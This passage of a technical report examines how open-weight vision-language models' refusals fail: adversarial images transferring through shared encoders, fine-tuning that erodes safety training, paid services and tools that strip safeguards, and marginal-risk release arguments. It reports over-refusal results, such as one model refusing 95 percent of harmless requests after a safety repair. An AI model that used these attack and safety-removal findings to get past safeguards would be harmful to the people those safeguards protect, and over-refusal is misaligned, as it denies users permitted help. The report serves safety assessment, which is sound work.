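The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 50 requests per model, so the increase for any one model could be due to chance, though the three increases together probably reflect a real effect. None of these models was its developer's strongest. Images tended to transfer better when they were made with a larger model, so more capable open-weight releases might be more useful for making them. The largest model that Cui and colleagues used to make images had 7 billion parameters.

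The failed transfers in Schaeffer and colleagues' study offer limited reassurance to a company whose closed model shares an encoder with an open one, because their images targeted complete models. An attacker who targets only the encoder can prepare the attack on the same component that the closed model uses. Further training of the closed model's copy would probably weaken the attack, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that transfer faded as a model's training continued. Outsiders often cannot tell which closed models are exposed, because developers do not always disclose how their models process images. A company that plans to publish an encoder from one of its hosted products should therefore test that product too.

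Transfer is a more immediate problem for modified copies of an open model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama text model on three datasets and found that the three versions had nearly identical internal vectors. Attacks on the vectors of one version often worked on the others. If the same is true for images, an image made to attack the original release will also work on many lightly modified versions.

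### How hard the tester tried

A model can appear robust because the attack was weak. Fox and colleagues, and Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues in *Robust CLIP* (2024), both measured how much altered images reduced accuracy on questions from VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs.

| Tester | Model | Largest change allowed | Accuracy before attack (percent) | Accuracy under attack (percent) |
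|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 8/255 | 87.4 | 79.0 |
| Fox and colleagues | Llama 3.2 Vision | 8/255 | 42.8 | 33.0 |
| Fox and colleagues | Llama 3.2 Vision | 16/255 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 4/255 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B with hardened encoder | 4/255 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

Schlarmann and colleagues reduced LLaVA's accuracy to zero with a change half as large as the one that lowered it by 8.4 points in the other test. The two LLaVA models differ in size and the scoring may differ too, but the strength of the attack is the most likely reason for the gap. Schlarmann and colleagues ran several attacks in turn and saved the most compute-intensive for the images on which the others had failed.

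Fox and colleagues provide only weak evidence that Llama is more robust than LLaVA. Llama's accuracy under attack was higher at the 16/255 limit than at 8/255. Every image allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a thorough search cannot do worse with the larger limit, and the attack evidently missed the worst images. Llama's starting accuracy was also far below the 75.2 percent that Meta reported, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their setup. They also describe the model as having 8 billion parameters, but Meta did not release Llama 3.2 Vision in that size.

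Carlini and colleagues checked existing attacks by running them on text puzzles built to have known solutions. The better attack solved 11.1 percent, and only 30.6 percent when it could change ten times as many tokens. Its earlier failures against Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was safe. An assessor who reports that an image attack failed should likewise show that the attack works on cases known to have solutions.

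### Defenses and attackers who know about them

The hardened encoder in the table is the work of Schlarmann and colleagues, who trained CLIP further so that altered images would produce nearly the same vectors as the originals. For each training image x, they found the allowed image z that moved the vectors furthest, then adjusted the new encoder φ to reduce

‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where φ₀ is the original encoder. Because the vectors for ordinary images stay similar, the new encoder fits an existing model without retraining the rest. The extra training took about 0.2 percent of the computation used for the original CLIP.

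The protection is partial and reduces accuracy somewhat. Under attack, LLaVA answered 30.5 percent of the VQAv2 questions correctly instead of none, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 6.2 points. On questions about text in images, it fell from 37.1 to 27.6 percent. The method mainly protects honest users from small changes made by third parties. A malicious user can make larger changes or put the ordinary CLIP back.

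Bachu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 extra safety training with vectors from different layers of its image encoder. Averaged over the layers, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 50.6 to 10.5 percent on requests from the collection used for training, but only from 62.7 to 42.4 percent on requests from elsewhere. A developer that tested only with requests from the training collection would overestimate the benefit.

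Wei and colleagues' defense works while the model runs. It estimates how far an image has pushed the internal vectors from refusal toward compliance, then subtracts that part of the change. The defense made three models safer across seven datasets with little loss of usefulness. But the tests used attacks from earlier papers, so they do not show what someone could do after studying the defense.

Filters that read images have the same weakness. According to Fox and colleagues, Meta found that pixel changes of up to 8/255 raised Llama Guard 3 Vision's misclassification rate for harmful content from 21 to 70 percent. An attacker can download that filter and practice on it. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) calls defense against adversarial images "an unresolved challenge", and these results are consistent with that.

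### What an assessor should report

A useful report would give attack success rates for all three levels of access.

| Attacker's access | Result to report | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Success rate of images calculated on the exact files for release, and of changes to the encoder layer used | The same requests with no image and with a blank one |
| Encoder alone | Success rate of images calculated without the language model | The same text with an ordinary image |
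| Outputs alone | Success rate of images made on other open-weight models, and of images from the new model on related closed ones | The same wording without the calculated image |

Each rate should also be reported with the image changes allowed, the computing time, the number of attempts per request and the scoring rule. Computing time matters most in tests of the whole model. If almost every attack eventually succeeds, the effort needed to succeed is more informative than another rate near 100 percent.

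The assessor should test any defense with attackers who have its code and can design new images against it, then repeat the test with the defense removed, because a malicious downloader would remove it. If these attacks take few resources and work on most requests, the developer should not count refusals as protection against anyone with the skill to run them, even if that person leaves the weights unchanged.

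## Testing whether refusals survive fine-tuning

Unlike adversarial images, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and it can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. An assessor has three cases to test.

| Case | Example | What to measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning | A hospital trains a model to read its forms | Refusals of harmful requests, before and after |
| Narrow harmful data | A company's training set contains offensive remarks about people in photographs | Answers to ordinary questions on other subjects |
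| Deliberate safety removal | Someone trains a model to comply with every request | Harmful requests answered, skills kept and the cost of the removal |

### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

Pretraining spreads a model's knowledge across billions of parameters, and refusal training leaves most of it in place. Refusing is a general behavior that covers many subjects, from fraud to explosives. Weakening that one behavior is enough to remove the refusals, whereas deleting the knowledge would require changing what the model has learned about each subject.

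Research on models' internals supports this. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model could determine whether it refused a request, and that models became much more willing to answer without that part (recounted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

The change to the weights can be small too. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, a cheap method that keeps the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the new matrix is

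W′ = W + BA,

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, and it limits how much the training can change. LoRA trains r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Rank 128 means about 6 percent. An addition of that size would be a poor way to teach a model chemistry, but it can change how the model responds to a question about chemistry.

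If this account is right, a model that never learned something dangerous should be safer than one that only refuses to discuss it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the pretraining data prevents misuse more robustly, although it calls the protections for open-weight models immature overall.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

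Developers often build a vision-language model by taking a text model that already refuses harmful requests and training it further on conversations about images. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the refusals survive this step by giving the same text-only requests to several text models and to the vision-language models built from them.

The text model Vicuna 7B answered 9.5 percent of 200 unsafe questions from XSTest, while LLaVA-1.5 7B, which is built on Vicuna, answered 26.5 percent. MiniGPT-v2 answered 16.5 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for the Llama 2 model it is built on. On the more openly harmful requests in AdvBench, the rate rose only from 3.3 percent for Vicuna to 6.5 percent for LLaVA, so a developer that ran only AdvBench might have dismissed the damage as minor.

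Meta's filter Llama Guard flagged 247 of the roughly 665,000 examples in LLaVA's training set as harmful. When Zong and colleagues retrained the model without them, it still answered 22.5 percent of the unsafe questions. The filter probably missed some harmful examples, but ordinary training seems to have caused most of the drop in refusals. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a similar risk for language models, where unusual but non-toxic examples may erode safety training about as much as deliberately harmful ones.

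LoRA did not preserve the refusals, although it trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. The LoRA version of LLaVA answered 31.0 percent of the unsafe questions. After the researchers removed the flagged examples, that rate fell to 21.5 percent, about the same as for full fine-tuning. They suspect that LoRA learns more readily from a few bad examples.

Llama 3.2 Vision probably avoided some of this damage, because Meta kept the language model's weights frozen while adding vision. That protects refusals of typed requests only until someone fine-tunes the released model, since they can change those weights too. Before release, a developer could measure the effect by fine-tuning the final weights on a few ordinary tasks, such as reading receipts or captioning photographs in another language, and repeating its refusal tests after each one.

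### Restoring refusals with VLGuard

Zong and colleagues also built a dataset, VLGuard, to restore refusals weakened by fine-tuning. Its training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 pairs of requests and answers, written with GPT-4V. Each harmful image comes with one request, and each harmless image comes with a safe request and an unsafe one, so the model has to learn which requests to refuse as well as how to refuse them.

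The main repair was to train LLaVA on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples from its original training data, which took less than an hour on two processors. The table shows percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model. The harmless look-alikes are 250 safe questions from XSTest that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

| Model | Unsafe typed questions answered | Requests about harmful images answered | Harmless look-alikes refused |
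|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, the original text model | 9.5 | Not applicable | 26.0 |
| LLaVA | 26.5 | 72.6 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA after VLGuard alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA after VLGuard and ordinary examples | 6.0 | 0.2 | 19.2 |

With the ordinary examples included, the repaired model refused fewer unsafe questions than with VLGuard alone, but it was much more usable. It refused fewer harmless questions than Vicuna had, whereas with VLGuard alone it refused more than half of the harmless questions.

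Safety data without images reduced LLaVA's harmful answers on AdvBench to zero, but the model still answered 56.6 percent of the requests about harmful images. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, text-only safety training also helped LLaVA little but helped the newer Qwen2-VL considerably, so whether the safety data needs images may depend on the model.

Fine-tuning on VLGuard did not make LLaVA robust. When the researchers added a simple jailbreak to the AdvBench requests, the fine-tuned model still answered 13.1 percent of them, down from 78.3 percent before fine-tuning. Since an hour of training was enough to add refusals, a similar amount of different training can probably remove them.

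### When the repair causes over-refusal

Not every newer model has shown the good balance found in LLaVA's results. Shayegani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rong and colleagues that used VLGuard to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers. The model's refusal rate on the harmless requests in MOSSBench, a test of over-refusal, rose from 21 to 95 percent.

How a repair affects helpfulness may depend on how well the repair data matches the model. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the same repair on two models. InternVL2-8B became overdefensive and noticeably less helpful, while LLaVA stayed as helpful as before. The paper attributes LLaVA's result to the ordinary examples in the repair data, which came from LLaVA's own training data. People who repair a downloaded model often do not have its original data.

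The model may also learn the wrong cue for refusing. According to *Safety Mirage* (2025), some words in VLGuard's requests nearly always came with a refusal and others with an answer. A version of LLaVA trained on the dataset picked up this pattern. It refused a harmful request but answered it after a one-word change, and it also refused harmless requests. A test that reuses the wording of the training data would miss both faults.

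To prevent over-refusal, Shayegani and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 8B harmless requests and added its correct answers to the safety training data. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests to mark something in an image rose from 9.7 to 96.5 percent, while its refusal rate on MOSSBench rose only from 15.3 to 24.7 percent.

They then changed the mixture. When the safety examples asked only for written answers, the refusal rate for marking requests fell to 1.8 percent, below where it started. When the safety examples asked only for marks on the image, the model refused harmful requests of both kinds, but its refusals on MOSSBench reached 55.0 percent. A repair can therefore make one kind of output safer and another less safe, so a developer has to test every kind of output the model offers.

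The method of counting refusals also affects these results. VLGuard's detector looks for fixed phrases, and *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) points out that some of these, such as "self-care" and "harm reduction", can appear in a helpful answer. Over-refusal rates from that detector are therefore upper limits.

### Narrow harmful data that spreads

Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples can change a model's behavior on subjects that the examples never mention. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In earlier experiments, language models trained only to write insecure code gave malicious advice about everyday life.

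In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tested whether this also happens in a model that reads images. They built a dataset of about 1,800 photographs of faces, each paired with a leading question and a racist or otherwise stereotyped answer. They then trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, for one pass over 1,500 of these examples, using LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256.

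Gulati and Raval then asked the model two sets of questions unrelated to the training: 150 text-only prompts on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and 250 questions about everyday photographs. The model answered each question three times, and another AI model, GLM-4.6V, scored the answers for misalignment from 0 (none) to 100 (severe). Gulati and Raval kept the worst of the three scores for each question and averaged them.

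Before training, Gemma scored 1.37 on the questions with images. After training at rank 128, it scored 70.71 with images and 41.19 with text alone. Raising the rank to 256 barely changed the image score, which was 71.38.

The rank 8 results show how a text-only check can miss damage from fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tunes Gemma at rank 8 on data that contains these examples, then tests the model with the 150 text prompts. The model scores 1.19 out of 100, and the company concludes that the training did no harm. When customers ask ordinary questions about photographs, the same model scores 39.12.

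The experiment does not prove that images themselves caused the difference. The two sets contain different questions, and all the training examples had images, so the model may have learned to be offensive mainly when it sees a photograph. Another team could separate these effects by asking the same questions with an image and with a written description of it. Whatever the cause, a developer has reason to test with images because users will give them to a vision-language model.

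The scores are also high partly because of how the answers were scored. Averaging all three answers instead of keeping the worst lowers the rank 128 score from 70.71 to 55.23, though the pattern across ranks stays the same. The judge was told to choose the higher range when in doubt. It also gave 95 out of 100 to a description of skydiving that had nothing to do with the picture, so some of the measured misalignment may just be error.

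The experiment measured how often the model gave bad answers to mostly harmless questions, not how often it refused harmful requests, so the score is not an attack success rate. A developer could miss this kind of damage by only counting refusals, or miss a loss of refusals by only asking harmless questions.

### One score for two experiments

Gulati and Raval also varied the share of harmful examples in the training data. With 10 percent harmful and 90 percent benign examples, they report a score of 39.12 ± 1.51 on the image questions. They report an identical score and margin for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, and they do not explain the match.

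The paper most likely reports one experiment's result twice. If the margins are standard errors, two independent experiments with the same true average would agree to two decimal places only about one time in 500, and the matching margins make a coincidence even less likely.

Readers cannot tell from the text which result is wrong. Gulati and Raval report the same number for both results and use it to calculate that 10 percent harmful data raised the score about 29-fold. Until they correct or confirm the number, both that claim and the size of the gap at rank 8 are uncertain. The rank 128 results, which do not depend on the repeated number, show a gap of almost 30 points between images and text.

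### Undoing the spread

A company that discovers the damage may not know which examples caused it. To simulate this, Gulati and Raval trained the rank 128 model again on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject, and its score fell from 70.71 to 40.79. They also tried adjusting the model's internal values while it answered, which at best lowered the score to 50.36. Neither approach brought the score close to the original 1.37, so a company that kept the earlier version would do better to restore it.

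The researchers also looked for a simple structure behind the bad behavior. They collected the model's internal vectors for misaligned answers and calculated how much of the variation lay along the k most important directions:

ρ(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²),

where each σ measures the strength of one direction and r here is the total number of directions. Ten directions accounted for 60 to 70 percent. Gulati and Raval conclude that the misalignment occupies a small part of the model's internal space, which would make it easier to monitor. However, they ran this calculation on the fine-tuned model's vectors, not on the differences from the original model. A model's ordinary vectors can also be concentrated in a few directions, so the result needs the same calculation on the original model for comparison.

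The study covers only one small model and one round of training. Gulati and Raval saw consistent patterns with other narrow datasets, but larger models and repeated fine-tuning remain open questions.

### Deliberate safety removal

Fine-tuning meant to remove refusals should weaken them more than fine-tuning that does so by accident, because the person doing it can choose the data and method for that purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200. According to Stokel-Walker, the altered model complied with every harmful request in a set of tests.

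Smaller models probably cost much less. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a May test by the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice, in which removal tools stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The altered models then gave dangerous answers about poisons and wrote code for stealing card details. Llama 3.3 is a text model. Gemma 3 accepts images, but the answers Mills lists do not depend on them.

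Altered models that people publish online vary more. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. Some of the people who publish them have little experience, and some models are too weak to answer well. A developer that tested its own release by copying an average public attempt would underestimate what a skilled person could do.

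None of these results is for Llama 3.2 Vision, Pixtral or Qwen-VL, but there is little reason to expect their refusals to be harder to remove. Llama 3.2 Vision contains the text layers of Llama 3.1, so methods that work on Llama text models will probably work on it for typed requests. Pixtral may have few refusals to begin with, according to its model card. Requests that depend on an image need to be measured separately, because Gulati and Raval show that changing the weights can affect the two kinds of input very differently.

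The developer is well placed to make that measurement before release. It can have a skilled team try to remove the refusals on several budgets, perhaps $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and keep the altered versions private. For each budget, the team would report its working hours, the compute and data it used, and the share of harmful requests the altered model answered with and without images. The developer should also retest the model's ordinary skills, since careless removal can damage them. A version that keeps most of its skills can then serve as the helpful-only variant for tests of dangerous capability.

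### Published variants without refusals

Sharing an altered model also spreads the cost of making it. If removing the refusals costs $1,200 and a thousand people download the result, the cost is $1.20 per download.

Several teams have counted altered models on Hugging Face, with different definitions.

| Source | Period | What the count covers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Up to March 2025 | Models without refusals | 11,598 |
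| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, merged models and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as lacking safeguards | More than 6,500 |

The numbers do not form a trend. Counting by tag is easy but misses altered models whose publishers leave the tag off. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its search results and did not check a sample by hand. Its totals count pages on the site, so one set of weights can be counted many times.

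The download figures may also be inflated. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use models whose refusals have been removed, reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model. The most downloaded entry, with 20 million downloads, or about a ninth of the total, has the same name as an ordinary pretrained model from Mistral AI. If it is that model, nobody removed its refusals.

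Growth within a single count is more informative. 10a Labs found about 89 new original variants a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. By then, a new tool had automated most of the work, which had previously required some knowledge of language models' internals. A cost estimate can therefore go out of date within months, even though the released weights stay the same.

Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama are the most common starting points. By 10a Labs' percentages, each family accounts for roughly 30 percent of the altered models, and Mistral AI's models account for about 9 percent. The count combines vision-language models with text models, so it does not show how many of the variants can read images. The differences between families mainly reflect how many people use each one, so they are not evidence that Llama's refusals are weaker than Mistral's.

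Modified versions of a model can appear soon after its release. On 11 November 2026, six days after TechNode reported the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Stokel-Walker wrote that a Hugging Face account was advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. The advertisement does not prove that the model's refusals had been removed, but it shows how little time a developer would have to react.

### Services that sell access

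At the end of August 2026, a startup in Palo Alto, California, began offering a version of GLM-5.3 without most of its refusals. Z.ai had published the original that month. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the startup promotes its version for offensive cybersecurity work and for testing other AI systems. The company says the model will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Mills gives a starting price of $20 a month.

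The startup claims that the model's reasoning and coding ability "carry over unchanged", but neither article includes test results to support this. The service produces only text, and the articles do not establish whether it accepts images.

10a Labs describes another company that sells access to models without refusals for as little as $0.20 per million input tokens. That company paid for an altered version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The altered version reportedly refuses 2.2 percent of requests, and volunteers then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

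Some customers have legitimate reasons to pay for models without refusals. Security professionals need to write attack code to test their own systems. Wright notes that many users complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool only "turns a model into an answering machine". Among 1,643 applications that 10a Labs linked to models without refusals, an AI classifier labeled 25 percent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

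Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research organization, called it "alarming" that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. These services also weaken one of the practical limits on misuse by giving anyone with a subscription access to models that need several terabytes of memory, which few people can run themselves. The companies can still monitor their customers, so those who want to avoid all oversight have a reason to download a smaller model and run it themselves.

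## Estimating what harm the model could add once refusals are gone

If a model's refusals are easy to remove, the decision to publish its weights depends mainly on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow.

### The argument in four steps

Developers who justify a release by its marginal risk reason roughly as follows.

1. Someone will remove the refusals, so the decision should not depend on them.
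2. The developer builds a helpful-only variant and measures what it can do in dangerous fields.
3. It runs the same tests on open-weight models that people can already download.
4. If the new model is no better, or only slightly better, publishing it adds little harm and the developer can go ahead.

Let Cₖ(m) be the score of model m on dangerous ability k without refusals. The new model then adds

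Δₖ = Cₖ(new) − max Cₖ(m),

where the maximum is over all the models already available. The developer publishes if every Δₖ is below some tolerance τ. The calculation has to cover each ability separately, because a model with an ordinary average score could still be the best at one dangerous task.

The idea comes from a debate about whether governments should restrict open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces it to a policy brief's recommendation to judge the risk of open models relative to closed models or older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed this into a six-step framework borrowed from computer security. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models, presents evidence of added risk, considers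 how easily new defenses could reduce it, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

In one of their two worked examples, they judged that open models added little risk of attackers finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. In the other, they found that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because people could fine-tune open image generators on photographs of a particular person and run them on a laptop, and no good defense seemed likely soon.

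The developers' argument is narrower than this framework because it compares models with each other and mostly leaves out attackers and defenses. Kapoor and colleagues warn that even the full framework cannot settle a release decision. It does not compare the benefits of publishing with the risks, and it covers only risks people have already thought of.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the argument to gpt-oss-120b, a text-only model it published in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that an attacker could not fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

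In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what a skilled attacker could do with an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. Then they trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking puzzles.

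In one test using long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert baseline of about 20 percent. A developer that tested only the released version would have reported no capability.

| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, a closed model | Fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point better on one internal test and worse on the others | gpt-oss was no better on any test |
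| Open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba | Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |

SecureBio, an outside tester, got similar results in biology. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

On an internal test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did clearly better than the other open models. gpt-oss would therefore have failed a rule that a release must add nothing to what open models can already do. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the addition was small, which is both a measurement and a judgment about how much is acceptable.

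The comparison had a useful bias toward overstating the relative danger of gpt-oss. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models for the same tasks, so it underestimated their worst-case capabilities. But the training dataset was small and the software tools were simple, so a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

The hacking results suggest that extra training does not always help. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not raise its scores, and the special training raised them only slightly. The model failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. That many failures would probably expose an attacker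 on a live system, but not someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

gpt-oss cannot read images. Inkling, which the US company Thinking Machines published on 15 July 2026, accepts text, images and audio. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company assessed both.

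Its internal tests had three tracks. The first covered CBRN weapons and hacking, and tested what the models knew and whether they could use it in realistic settings. The second covered ordinary misuse, including tasks in which the model operated software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, with text, image and audio inputs. This third track is much broader than anything Meta, Mistral AI or Alibaba described for their 2023 and 2024 releases.

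Four outside organizations received early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse and violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in CBRN and cybersecurity. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated.

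Thinking Machines then fine-tuned helpful-only variants of both models and ran them on its CBRN and hacking tests. It reports that the variants gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that publishing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond what those existing models already posed.

| Part of the assessment | Images used | Published result |
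|---|---|---|
| CBRN and hacking | Not stated | In line with other open-weight models |
| General misuse | Not stated | In line with other open-weight models |
| Harmful prompts and look-alikes | Yes | In line with other open-weight models |
| Four outside testers | Not stated | No meaningful increase in real-world risk found |
| Helpful-only variants | Not stated | No new uplift in CBRN or hacking |
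| Public refusal benchmarks | No, text only | Numerical scores |

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 98.6 percent on StrongREJECT, a set of openly harmful requests. FORTRESS has both adversarial and benign prompts. Inkling scored 78.0 percent on the adversarial ones, narrowly the best of the six open models in the table, and 95.9 percent on the benign ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0 percent on the adversarial prompts but only 55.1 percent on the benign ones, which suggests heavy over-refusal.

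These scores are useful to a company that plans to run Inkling as published. They are almost no help in estimating marginal risk, because they measure the model's refusals, and estimating marginal risk means assuming that someone will remove them. The conclusion depends on results from the helpful-only variants, but Thinking Machines gives no scores for them and doesn't say how many test questions it used or which models it compared them with. It also doesn't define "material." OpenAI published its gpt-oss scores with confidence intervals, so a developer can give figures of this kind without revealing a method that could be misused.

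The conclusion is still plausible. Thinking Machines' launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), states that the model is not the strongest available, open or closed, and the general benchmarks in the model card are consistent with this. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 percent on a test of command-line work, compared with 63.8 percent for Inkling. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 91.1 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 87.2 percent for Inkling. A model that trails in both areas is unlikely to be the best open model for hacking or biology. But readers have to infer this from tests of ordinary skills, even though Thinking Machines had measured the dangerous ones directly.

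The fine-tuning was also less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes variants trained to comply with harmful requests, but does not mention training them to be better at biology or hacking. The test therefore shows what someone gets by removing the refusals, but a well-funded attacker might go further.

### Small additions accumulate

Suppose every developer follows the rule and accepts an addition of up to 3 percentage points on some test of dangerous knowledge. If the best open model scores 20 percent, a new release that scores 23 percent passes and becomes part of the baseline for the next one, which may score 26 percent. After ten such releases, the best open model could score 50 percent, although no developer added more than 3 points. In general, if each release may add up to τ, n releases can raise the level by up to nτ.

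Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They warn that a series of open releases could progressively push capabilities to a high or critical level without any clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI's first question did that, since "High" is a fixed level that does not depend on what other companies have published. A rule with both parts would allow a release only if

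Δₖ ≤ τ and Cₖ(new) < H

for every ability k, where H is the ceiling.

The ceiling stops the gradual climb, but if a model above H is already available for download, a second developer cannot remove it by withholding a similar model. Thinking Machines makes a similar point about Inkling, saying that defenders already have to deal with models at or above its level.

That reply is strongest when the two models are close substitutes, but a later model with the same score may be smaller, more reliable or easier to fine-tune. Even when compressed, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory, while Inkling-Small needs 180 and can run on a single high-end processor. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that the smaller model matches or beats the larger one on several coding and science tests. A test that compared only scores would find that Inkling-Small added nothing,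 despite its lower memory requirement.

Thinking Machines says it considered whether accessibility, customization or the ability to handle images and sound made harmful capabilities easier to use. It concluded that neither model meaningfully broadened access, because comparable or stronger models were already available. The card offers some support for this conclusion about Inkling-Small, since DeepSeek V4 Flash is about the same size and also scored 40 percent on a general index of AI capability. A better comparison would measure the dangerous abilities of models that need similar hardware.

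### Which model is the baseline?

How much harm the model appears to add also depends on what the developer compares it with. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. A model that does no better than web search adds nothing over that baseline, but it might look alarming if assessed without one, because it can give accurate facts about dangerous pathogens.

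A closed model is a risky baseline for an open release because its owner can improve its filters or withdraw it, so its capabilities may not stay available to attackers. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 in biology to estimate what attackers could get from a closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The baseline is reasonable if the closed model's safeguards are easy to defeat, and Kapoor and colleagues likewise advise against assuming that closed releases are safe.

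The strongest open model overall may be the wrong baseline for a vision-language model. In the Inkling card, GLM-5.2 had the best score of the open models on many of the text tests, but the card gives no image scores for it, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Nemotron 3 Ultra. If the comparison models cannot read images, they provide no baseline for harm that depends on images. The developer needs to compare against the strongest open model for each ability and each kind of input, even if that means using several models.

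Wallace and colleagues addressed this problem by testing several open models and giving gpt-oss the more favorable setup, so that any rival that still did better was probably more capable. The outside tests left out Kimi K2 and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models because both appeared after SecureBio had finished its analysis. These releases changed the baseline before OpenAI published gpt-oss.

### GLM-5.3 and a moving baseline

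The best open-weight model for hacking changed repeatedly in the summer of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, published in June, matched the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI then found that Kimi K3, released in July, outperformed GLM-5.2. By mid-September, it rated Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

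In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview because it could build complete attacks on software by itself. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind, in Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. According to Vonk's summary of the main results, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points if the attempts were independent, so the test does not reliably distinguish the two models.

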